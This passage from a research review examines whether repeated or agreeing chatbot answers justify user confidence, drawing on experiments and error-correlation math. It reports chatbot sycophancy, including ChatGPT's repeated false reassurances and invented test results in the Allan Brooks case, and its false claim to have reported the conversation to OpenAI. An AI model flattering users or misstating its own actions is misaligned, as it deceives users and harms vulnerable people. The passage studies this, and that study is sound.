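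If ρ is 0.5, slightly below the correlations among the three prediction-market models, both models are wrong on 19.5% of questions and both are right on 59.5%. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues found on average, they share a wrong answer on 11.7% of questions. When they agree, they are right only 84% of the time. In these examples, a second model's agreement is slightly stronger evidence than one matching re-ask (81%) but much weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

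Checking an answer with a model from a different family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on pairs of opposite claims, using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so a less similar model is no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

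Adding more advisers soon stops helping. The effective number of independent advisers is commonly calculated as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of advisers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten runs worth about 1.4 independent advisers. Even a thousand runs would be worth less than 1.5, since the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

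The benefit of asking different models is limited by how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which examined 67 models, notes that no way of choosing among their answers can succeed when none of them is right. The models almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question, but they sometimes did when they had to write their own answers, even to the same science questions. The gardener's question also requires a written answer. Even when one model is right, the user still has to know which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right about 14 percentage points less often.

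### Agreement that is too good to be true

If a shared fault can produce agreement, a lot of agreement may be a reason for suspicion. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police line-up. They estimate from experimental data that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at these line-ups pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

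If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, these figures give a probability of guilt of about 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect, but only about 59% after ten have. Ten honest witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all pick the suspect, even a guilty one, so their unanimity suggests that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court had to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned to death.

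Confidence falls in this example because bias produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. The formula for re-asks doesn't allow for that, since it assumes that the model repeats every correct answer. If a correct answer has only a 90% chance of recurring each time, while self-consistent errors still always recur and the other numbers are unchanged, the probability of being correct peaks at 83% after two or three matches and falls to 71% after ten.

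In practice, some correct answers probably recur every time and others only sometimes. If 80% of them always recur and the rest recur half the time, the probability that a repeated answer is correct levels off at 85%, without a noticeable fall. A user therefore has little reason to become less confident when a chatbot gives the same answer ten times, but the tenth match shouldn't make them more confident either.

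Users could notice from experience that a chatbot's repeated answers are not independent, because they match too often. If six answers to a two-option question were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, all six would match only about 12% of the time. In the first worked example, all six match 80% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues propose using unusually low disagreement to detect dependence between AI advisers, after allowing for easy questions, on which even independent advisers would nearly always agree.

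### When it is rational to update

A user can reasonably gain some confidence from a repeated answer. In the worked example, a user who goes from 70% to 81% after asking again and getting the same answer has judged the evidence correctly. Repetition is the strongest evidence when the user asks again in a new conversation, the question doesn't suggest an answer, and the chatbot's wrong answers tend to vary. Someone who has often seen a chatbot invent a different date or reference each time has good reason to take a stable one more seriously. Most of the gain in confidence should come from the first one or two matching answers.

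A repeated answer can also come with new evidence. If the chatbot looks up a canning guide before answering again, or works through a calculation it had skipped, the user should give weight to the guide or the calculation, but almost none to the repetition itself.

Asking about the opposite claim can reveal errors that repeating the same question misses. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which a user can see without knowing the answer. The gardener could ask in separate conversations whether a boiling-water bath is safe for green beans and whether it is unsafe. Two yeses would reveal an error, but a chatbot that consistently repeats the myth that it is safe would pass. In this study, up to 37% of the claims that two models both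 accepted were false, and many of these shared errors involved no contradiction.

A repeated answer can justify some added confidence, so an experiment on chatbot users shouldn't count every rise in confidence as a mistake. It would need to compare the actual rise with the rise that the repetition justified. Researchers could estimate the justified rise by asking the same model many questions with known answers and counting how often its right and wrong answers recur. When a chatbot only restates an earlier answer, the justified rise would usually be close to zero.

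Giving repetition too much weight also makes an error harder to correct. Suppose the gardener has had five matching answers that the boiling-water bath is safe, then reads in a canning guide that it is unsafe. Assume the guide is right 99% of the time and independent of the chatbot. Starting from the justified 87%, the gardener should give the bath about a 7% chance of being safe. A gardener who had counted every match as independent would start from 98% and still give it a 35% chance after weighing the guide correctly.

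## How do users respond when a chatbot's answers agree?

Several experiments have given people more than one AI answer to the same question and compared their reactions when the answers agreed and when they conflicted. Most did not compare several matching answers with a single answer. The answers usually appeared together or came from several AI advisers, so these experiments are more like asking a chatbot again, or asking several chatbots, than like hearing one chatbot repeat itself in a conversation.

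### Two or three passages with the same wrong answer

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, came close to the ideal experiment. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant called Infomigo. Each passage named either the United Kingdom or Germany and supported that answer with details about universities and research institutes. The researchers used ChatGPT to paraphrase the passages, then edited them so that passages with the same answer differed only in wording.

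Eighteen participants read each of the 14 combinations of right and wrong passages. Three of these groups read one, two and three passages respectively, all naming Germany, which is almost exactly the comparison the ideal experiment needs. But Lee and colleagues mainly analysed how capable participants thought the AI was and how well they did on three comprehension questions, rather than whether they believed the wrong answer. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers, but the researchers do not report whether these ratings rose with the number of matching passages.

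The best available substitute is the number of people who gave up their first answer. The table covers participants who answered correctly at first but read only wrong passages, and those who answered incorrectly at first but read only correct ones.

| Passages read | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Two that agreed | 7 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
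| Three that agreed | 8 of 9 | 11 of 12 |

Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and read only wrong passages, 18 ended up with the wrong one. All three people in the first row did so after reading a single passage, so a second or third could not have increased that proportion. The final question was part of a reading test, so some participants may have reported what the passages claimed without believing it.

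Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to adopt the majority answer. When two of the three passages gave one answer and the third gave another, 38 of the 54 participants who had initially disagreed with the majority adopted its answer (70%). When all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 did so (95%). Some people took repetition as evidence even when the passages disagreed. One said, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

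Participants also rated the AI as less capable when its passages conflicted. The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations after Lee and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as the share of passages that were right. A second analysis suggests that conflict lowered the ratings, rather than agreement raising them. The researchers resampled their data to simulate AIs that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, people who had read one passage gave the AI the highest average rating. This was true even at 98%, where three passages would all be right about 94% of the time if errors were independent, so nearly everyone who read three would see agreement.

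The second and third matching passages therefore did not visibly improve the AI's reputation. This evidence is weak because the simulated readers of a very accurate AI are mostly the same 18 people counted many times. With groups of 18, a comparison between one wrong passage and three would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.95 standard deviations, which is much larger than the average illusory truth effect of 0.37.

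Agreement may also make people read less carefully, because they see no contradiction that would make them slow down. Lee and colleagues estimated that conflict between passages raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations after adjusting for how many passages were right. Average scores were similar before this adjustment, but they depended heavily on the number of right passages, and agreeing sets were either entirely right or entirely wrong. The benefit of conflict was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Participants said that contradictory answers had made them stop and reconsider.

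### Ten matching answers at once

A small study helps explain why matching answers might reassure people. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) recruited 19 people at Harvard, nearly all graduate students. Each participant worked on one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic puzzle about siblings, or how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. They first thought of their own answer, then looked at a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten, and another set of ten in which colours marked similar sentences. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last.

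The researchers told participants to imagine that they had asked the model the same question ten separate times, so the sets of ten answers simulate re-asking. After each set, participants filled in questionnaires about their trust in the model, how human it seemed and how much effort the task had taken. Their responses did not differ significantly between seeing one answer and seeing ten.

In the interviews, however, some participants said that matching answers had increased their trust. One participant with the Jupiter question said they would assume an answer was correct if the model always gave it, and added, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another came to trust the model after getting the same response ten times, because this suggested to them that it was confident and might be drawing on a reliable source or database. A participant with the lightbulb question said the overlap between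 answers made the model seem reliable.

The questionnaire results are weak evidence against these comments. Nineteen people are too few to detect a modest effect, as Swoopes and colleagues acknowledge. Their main test also pooled two kinds of questions, those on which the ten answers agreed and those on which they conflicted. If the Jupiter group became more trusting and the logic group less so, the average could stay the same even if both groups reacted strongly. Only four or five people worked on each question, so looking at the groups separately doesn't settle the matter.

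The interviews have a different weakness. Participants had just seen both one answer and ten answers to the same question, and the contrast may have made them think about consistency more than they would at home. Those who said they wouldn't check an answer might also still check it in practice. The comments are good evidence that some people treat consistency as a form of verification, but can't show how common this is or how much confidence it adds.

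Trusting the model did no harm in the Jupiter group, since Jupiter is denser than Saturn, but the same habit could fail on the logic puzzle. In the puzzle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so Clarissa must be the one with an elder brother. The single GPT-4 answer that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce names Keira. Eight of the ten answers in their example set also begin by naming Keira, though some later contradict themselves, so anyone who went with the most common answer would have chosen the wrong person.

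The variation in the answers protected these participants. One said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, while a range of answers showed that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". They would have had no such warning if the model had repeated the same error. But the variation did not make everyone trust the model less. One participant took the differences between the lightbulb answers as a sign that the model knew a lot, and another thought that varied advice made it seem more human.

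### Advisers that agree or split

Larger experiments with several AI advisers can show how strongly people respond to agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each, they made a first prediction, read the advisers' predictions one at a time, and then made a final prediction. They rated their confidence from 0 to 6 each time.

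The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the main reasons for each prediction into a short explanation, so the advice read like a chatbot's even though a tree had chosen the answer.

This part of the study had 260 participants. In two of the three tasks, people with three AI advisers made more accurate final predictions than people with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further. Having more advisers did not generally make people more confident either. In the dating task, average confidence rose by 0.31 points after advice from one AI, 0.13 after advice from three and 0.21 after advice from five. But these averages combine cases where the advisers agreed with cases where they didn't.

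When three advisers agreed, confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points, depending on the task. When they split two to one, it fell by 0.21 to 0.23 points. Five advisers who all agreed raised confidence by 0.34 to 0.49 points, no more than three who agreed. This resembles the pattern in experiments on repeated statements, where most of the gain comes from the early repetitions, although different people saw the panels of three and five.

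Agreement among the advisers also made participants more likely to change their predictions. When participants' first prediction differed from the majority's, they adopted the majority view 56% to 84% of the time if all three advisers agreed, and 28% to 44% of the time if one dissented. These figures include cases where the participant was right and the advisers were wrong, and the table shows how often people switched in those cases.

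| Task | One adviser | Three, split two to one | Three, all agreeing | Five, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 51% | 40% | 79% | 80% |
| Reoffending | 27% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| Dating | 44% | 35% | 68% | 56% |

People gave up a correct answer far more often when three advisers were wrong together than when a single adviser was wrong. Repetition alone may not explain the difference, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose at random when the advisers would agree. All three were wrong only on cases with some misleading feature, perhaps an unusually low income for someone with an advanced degree. Such a case would probably mislead people too, and the explanations for the wrong answer would sound convincing. In the income and dating tasks, participants were more confident even before seeing the advice on cases where the three advisers agreed. The percentages also rest on few cases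 per participant.

Some of the extra deference was also sensible, because agreement among the advisers provided real information. They agreed more often on easy cases, so they were more likely to be right when they were unanimous. Two participants described this kind of reasoning. One decided to change answers by treating the panel as a majority vote, and another wrote that after several opposing views "the majority seemed more correct". A chatbot's restatement provides much less information, but a user who has learned to trust agreement in general may not distinguish it from agreement among several advisers.

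In a further group of 88 people, making the three advisers seem more human by giving them faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. People may not need to feel part of a group to follow its advice.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, did randomly assign participants to different patterns of agreement among AI agents. The 127 participants discussed one question of fact and one of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Before the chat and after each of its four rounds, they rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant's view throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In the third condition, one agent opposed it at first, a second joined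 in round three, and the last joined in round four.

On questions of fact, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them (the majority condition). Opinions changed 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than in the spreading condition, depending on the round. After the second and third rounds, confidence had also risen 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations more in the majority condition than with a lone dissenter (the minority condition). In the spreading condition, confidence rose later, and by the end it had risen 0.77 standard deviations more than in the minority condition. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

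Lee and Lee suggest that agreement that grows over time can feel like accumulating evidence. If so, a chatbot's restatements might have a similar effect, because they also accumulate. But participants may have changed their minds because they read more arguments. If each agent spoke once a round, participants read twelve opposing messages in the majority condition, seven in the spreading condition and four in the minority condition. Participants also rated their confidence in whatever opinion they held at the time, so a rise could mean that they had adopted the agents' view or had become more certain that it was wrong.

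When agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, participants often concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held their original view more firmly. In the spreading condition, participants could also become suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why. These participants' comments are a rare sign that repetition by an AI can backfire. But they come from people whose stated opinions the agents were meant to oppose, and someone who asks how to preserve beans usually has no opinion to defend. Users are more likely to resist when they object to an answer and the chatbot merely repeats it.

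### When the second answer is longer or more assured

A chatbot's second answer to a question seldom repeats the first exactly. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question. They got the second answer by asking again, rewording the question or asking whether the first answer was correct. The most common difference was in wording. In other pairs, one answer had more supporting details, explained the same details at greater length, used different details or gave another main answer. Extra details or longer explanations could by themselves raise users' confidence.

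Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how the detail and tone of an AI response affect belief without repetition. Their 304 American participants rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They then read one AI response and rated it again. A response with little detail had one source and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

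The study separates two kinds of change. A belief switch means crossing the midpoint of the scale, for example from thinking a claim false to thinking it true. Belief shift measures movement towards the AI's position, whether or not the person crosses the midpoint:

shift = *a* × (*x*_after − *x*_before)

Here *x* is the rating, and *a* is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A gardener who goes from 60% to 75% sure that a boiling-water bath is safe, after a chatbot says that it is, has a shift of +15 but hasn't switched sides. An experiment that recorded only switches would miss this change. It would also miss any increase in confidence among people who accepted the chatbot's first answer, because they already agree with the chatbot and can become surer only without switching.

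More detail increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. For a rough comparison, the average illusory truth effect is about 5% of the range of Hassan and Barber's truth scale. Adding a second source and some statistics could therefore raise belief by almost as much as repetition typically does.

Beliefs moved furthest towards the AI's position when its tone was neutral, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 after emphatic responses and 10.6 after hedged ones. A neutral tone roughly doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedging, while an emphatic tone did not significantly raise them. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence puts people off. They also noticed that their language model hedged only when asked to, so the neutral condition was its ordinary style. A more emphatic second answer, such as "yes, it is definitely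 safe", may therefore be little more persuasive. Dropping a "might" or "possibly" from the first answer would probably make more difference.

People who were less sure at the start changed their beliefs more, and differences in detail and tone also affected them more. A novice gardener is unsure before the first answer, but may be surer by the time the second one comes.

In the factual task, the AI was always right, so these results can't show whether detail makes a false answer equally persuasive. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the responses. Some of the benefit depended on understanding the response, and in nearly 10% of all trials people misidentified which side the AI was on. A restatement could therefore increase belief even if familiarity had no effect, because a reader who misunderstood the first answer may understand the second and move towards the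 chatbot's position.

An experiment could separate the effects of repetition and detail. One group would read a short answer, then a detailed one that restated it. The other group would read a neutral turn about as long as the short answer, then the same detailed answer. Both groups would have seen the same evidence, so if the first group was more confident, repetition would be the likely reason.

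A chatbot's expressed confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to make 120 predictions each about whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone again. They stated their confidence in each prediction as a percentage. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working without its help were right about 64% of the time.

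During the middle stage, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's, even though they stated it before seeing the AI's prediction for each case. Some of this change remained in the last stage, without the AI. Most participants were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made their calibration worse. More accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident in the first stage, but accuracy and confidence were not significantly related in the other two.

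The AI had a stronger influence on decisions that people made with its advice. Among participants who used it as an adviser, average confidence in their own first predictions differed from the AI's average confidence by 7.9 percentage points. After they saw its advice and made a final decision, the gap was 3.0 points. Li and colleagues think people partly adopt the AI's confidence along with its answer.

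The study had no comparison group that worked without an AI throughout. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so some of the convergence could have come from growing more comfortable with the task. But people who started out more confident than the AI tended to become less so, which practice alone does not easily explain. The study also used percentages from a prediction program, and a chatbot's assured prose may affect people differently.

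If confidence does spread in this way, a chatbot that confidently restates a false instruction could make a user surer of it even without any effect of familiarity. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the convergence, and it was no longer significant in the last stage. A gardener whose jars are still on the shelf gets no such feedback. After an evening of confident replies about beans, the gardener might even be more confident about a canning question the chatbot never answered.

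## Do users notice when a chatbot keeps being wrong?

Users who get several wrong answers from a chatbot could limit the harm by learning to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on whether people do this. The assistants were wrong about a different question each time, so the experiments test how well users recognize an unreliable assistant, not whether repeating one false answer makes it more convincing.

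### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The students got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

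Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, spending up to five minutes on each. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The first four conversations were about questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the student's group, the model argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of these conversations. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

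The fifth conversation tested what the students had learned about the model. It concerned a question on which the student had felt unsure, with an average confidence of 21%, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It was therefore right about half the time. Unsure people may change their answers anyway, so Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

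Here *c* is the student's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. The formula gives an average of 40%.

Students switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had never been right. Feedback clearly made them more careful, but even after four errors out of four, they followed the model more often than chance would predict. In a survey afterwards, these students rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

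The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. The difference between the groups disappeared, with switching rates of 90% for the model that had always been right and 89% for the one that had always been wrong.

The third experiment made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned the 420 students to get feedback or not, so differences between groups of students could not explain the result. Some students saw a one-line hint for each question instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer to the last question.

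| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback on earlier answers | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, conversation, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversation, confident students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, conversation, confident students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
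| Third, one-line hint, confident students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint, confident students | No | 19% | – | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant talked 48% of confident students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the always-right one. That difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups had only 97 students in total, so by a rough calculation the always-wrong assistant's true rate could be anywhere from 10 points lower than the other's to 30 points higher. The experiment therefore can't rule out that people learn a little about an adviser without feedback, but it does show that they learn much less than they do with feedback.

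### What the students noticed

The students noticed the errors to some extent. In the second experiment, they rated how often the model had said something wrong at 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right. During the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. But rejecting particular false answers did not make them more sceptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

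Existing knowledge helped mainly when people were confident in it. Across the experiments, models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, by about 1 percentage point when people were 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points when they were 90% sure. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confident in a correct answer and therefore hard to mislead.

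Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their questionnaire score.

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and payment might have made people more careful. Incentives don't seem to remove the problem, though. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A gardener who reads a fluent answer may likewise can their beans instead of deciding that they don't know enough to do it.

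### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found little evidence that experience with a chatbot builds trust, which would make a user who had asked many questions easier to mislead than a new one. In the second experiment, students followed the model about as often at the end of the first four conversations as at the beginning. In the third, the one exception was the always-right assistant without feedback, whose success rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations. The 100% figure comes from only 18 conversations, and success fell to 38% on the harder final question.

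The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time and human advisers did so 50% of the time. After four correct answers, the rates were 90% and 51%, but neither increase was statistically significant. A comparison that better balanced true and false answers suggested that a good record helped GPT-5, but this result was less clear when more of the data was included. Overall, people seemed to trust the models from the start and to lose that trust only when they learned about errors.

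When users trust a chatbot this much from the start, it can mislead them with a wrong answer it gives only once, so repeating the answer is unlikely to persuade many more of them.

The length of the conversations offers weak evidence about repetition, because the model usually defended the same answer over several messages. In the second experiment, each extra message was associated with about 15% lower odds of persuasion, a barely significant result. The third and fourth experiments found no relationship. These results give no sign that insisting works, but they can't show that it backfires either, because students decided how long to talk and those who disagreed probably wrote more.

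In some conversations, the assistant and the student also agreed from the start. In the third experiment, these students became slightly less confident in the shared answer, by 8 points on a scale from −100 to +100. Jones and colleagues had picked answers that the students were very sure of, so confidence had little room to rise. Extreme ratings also tend to be less extreme the second time.

### Bare hints

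The hints in the third experiment gave an answer but no reasons. Across all conditions, they persuaded confident students 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback made students more selective in both cases. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that students may have learned whether the assistant's answer was a useful signal, without developing anything like trust in a conversation partner.

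When a chatbot restates its conclusion without adding a reason, it is doing something closer to giving a hint than having a conversation. The low success rate of hints suggests that much of a chatbot's influence comes from its explanations and its replies to objections. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the instructions called the source of the hints "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner "an advisor", and the students spent longer with the advisor.

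Jones and colleagues showed each hint only once. Researchers could easily use hints to study repetition by showing one group a hint once and another group the same hint three times, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the groups' confidence.

### Becoming surer without learning anything

Chatbots also tend to agree with and flatter their users, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this can make even a perfectly logical person more confident in a false belief. This can happen if the person assumes that the chatbot's examples come from the world at large, when the chatbot chose them to fit what the person said.

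Suppose that a user has seen some initial evidence *d*₀ and tells the chatbot their best guess, *h*\*. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁. The user then updates the probability of each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

If the chatbot draws its examples from reality, the true hypothesis will fit them best in the long run, and the user will come to believe it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution they would have if the user's guess *h*\* were true, so they fit the guess whether or not it is right.

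In an invented example, gardeners want to know whether yellow leaves on their beans usually come from too much water or too little. They all think overwatering is 60% likely to be the usual cause. If it is, 80% of yellowing plants will be in wet soil, and if it isn't, 20% will be. Each example of a yellowing plant in wet soil therefore multiplies the odds that overwatering is the usual cause by four, and each example in dry soil divides them by four.

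A gardener who suggests overwatering to a sycophantic chatbot might get four examples in wet soil and one in dry soil, and become 99% sure that overwatering is the problem. Another who suggests underwatering might get the reverse and become 98% sure of that. Both reason correctly from the examples but learn nothing about their beans, because the examples were chosen to fit what they suggested.

Individual users become more certain, but the average belief across many users doesn't change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth. If 60% of the gardeners suggest overwatering and 40% suggest underwatering, the average probability they give to overwatering after one example is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general, assuming that users suggest each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it.

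The gardener's mistake resembles correlation neglect, since the chatbot's evidence depends on the gardener's own guess. It differs from being persuaded by a restatement because the chatbot supplies something new each time. A gardener who asks for examples of people who safely boil their beans may get five true stories, and could reasonably think five stories are better evidence than one. Hearing the same story five times gives a logical person no reason to be more confident, so this analysis can't explain an effect of pure repetition.

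### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that followed the rule.

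One version of the chatbot chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Another chose sequences that contradicted it, such as 2, 8, 14. A third used even numbers picked at random in advance, and a fourth had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
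| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People whose chatbot had no special instructions became slightly more confident, although 94% of them had not found the rule. They did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Random sequences helped most, probably because they often ruled out a wrong guess.

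Confidence rose only slightly with the ordinary chatbot, so most of the contrast in the table comes from the large drop among people who saw random sequences. Participants rated whatever guess they held at the time, so part of this drop reflects people who had given up their first guess and were unsure of the next. About 16% of the random group also gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, and this difference could have distorted the comparison. The clearest result is that people who saw agreeable examples kept their confidence when it should have fallen.

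### A user who asked more than fifty times

The most detailed public record of a user seeking reassurance from a chatbot is Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which lasted 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed it in the *New York Times* article *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*. Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, began by asking about the number pi. ChatGPT praised his ideas about mathematics and eventually convinced him that he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

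Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time, it told him the discovery was real. When he asked near the end whether it might all have been a hallucination, it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance it was real at close to zero. Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it admitted the discovery was not real.

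The earlier story was still affecting ChatGPT's replies when it gave all 50 reassuring answers, so they were not separate checks, though they may look that way to a user. Gemini saw only a summary. To test whether this mattered, Hill and Freedman gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the original conversation to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, which suggests that Gemini's fresh start mattered more than the change of company.

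The case can't show how much the repetition contributed. ChatGPT also invented test results, wrote business plans and warned of surveillance, and Brooks was skipping meals and staying up late. He may even have asked so many times because reassurance never fully settled his doubts. Nobody recorded how confident he was along the way, and there is no way to know what he would have believed after one reassurance instead of 50.

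Another false claim from the same conversation made someone with much more technical knowledge doubt himself. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, knew this when he read the transcript. But he found the claims "so convincing and so adamant" that he began to wonder whether he was mistaken, and asked the company. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

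Adler's doubt is only an anecdote, but he checked by asking the company that built the chatbot whether its answer was true, which most users can't do.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Because they selected conversations from people who reported harm and had no ordinary ones for comparison, the figure doesn't show how common such conversations are or whether sycophancy caused the harm.

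### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot that kept returning to the same point for weeks had little effect on users' views. The effect should have been large if every mention of a claim made it a little more believable. The researchers built their own chatbot, and 3,160 American voters who had already used it for four weeks took part in the experiment.

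For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject was relevant. The other participants used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

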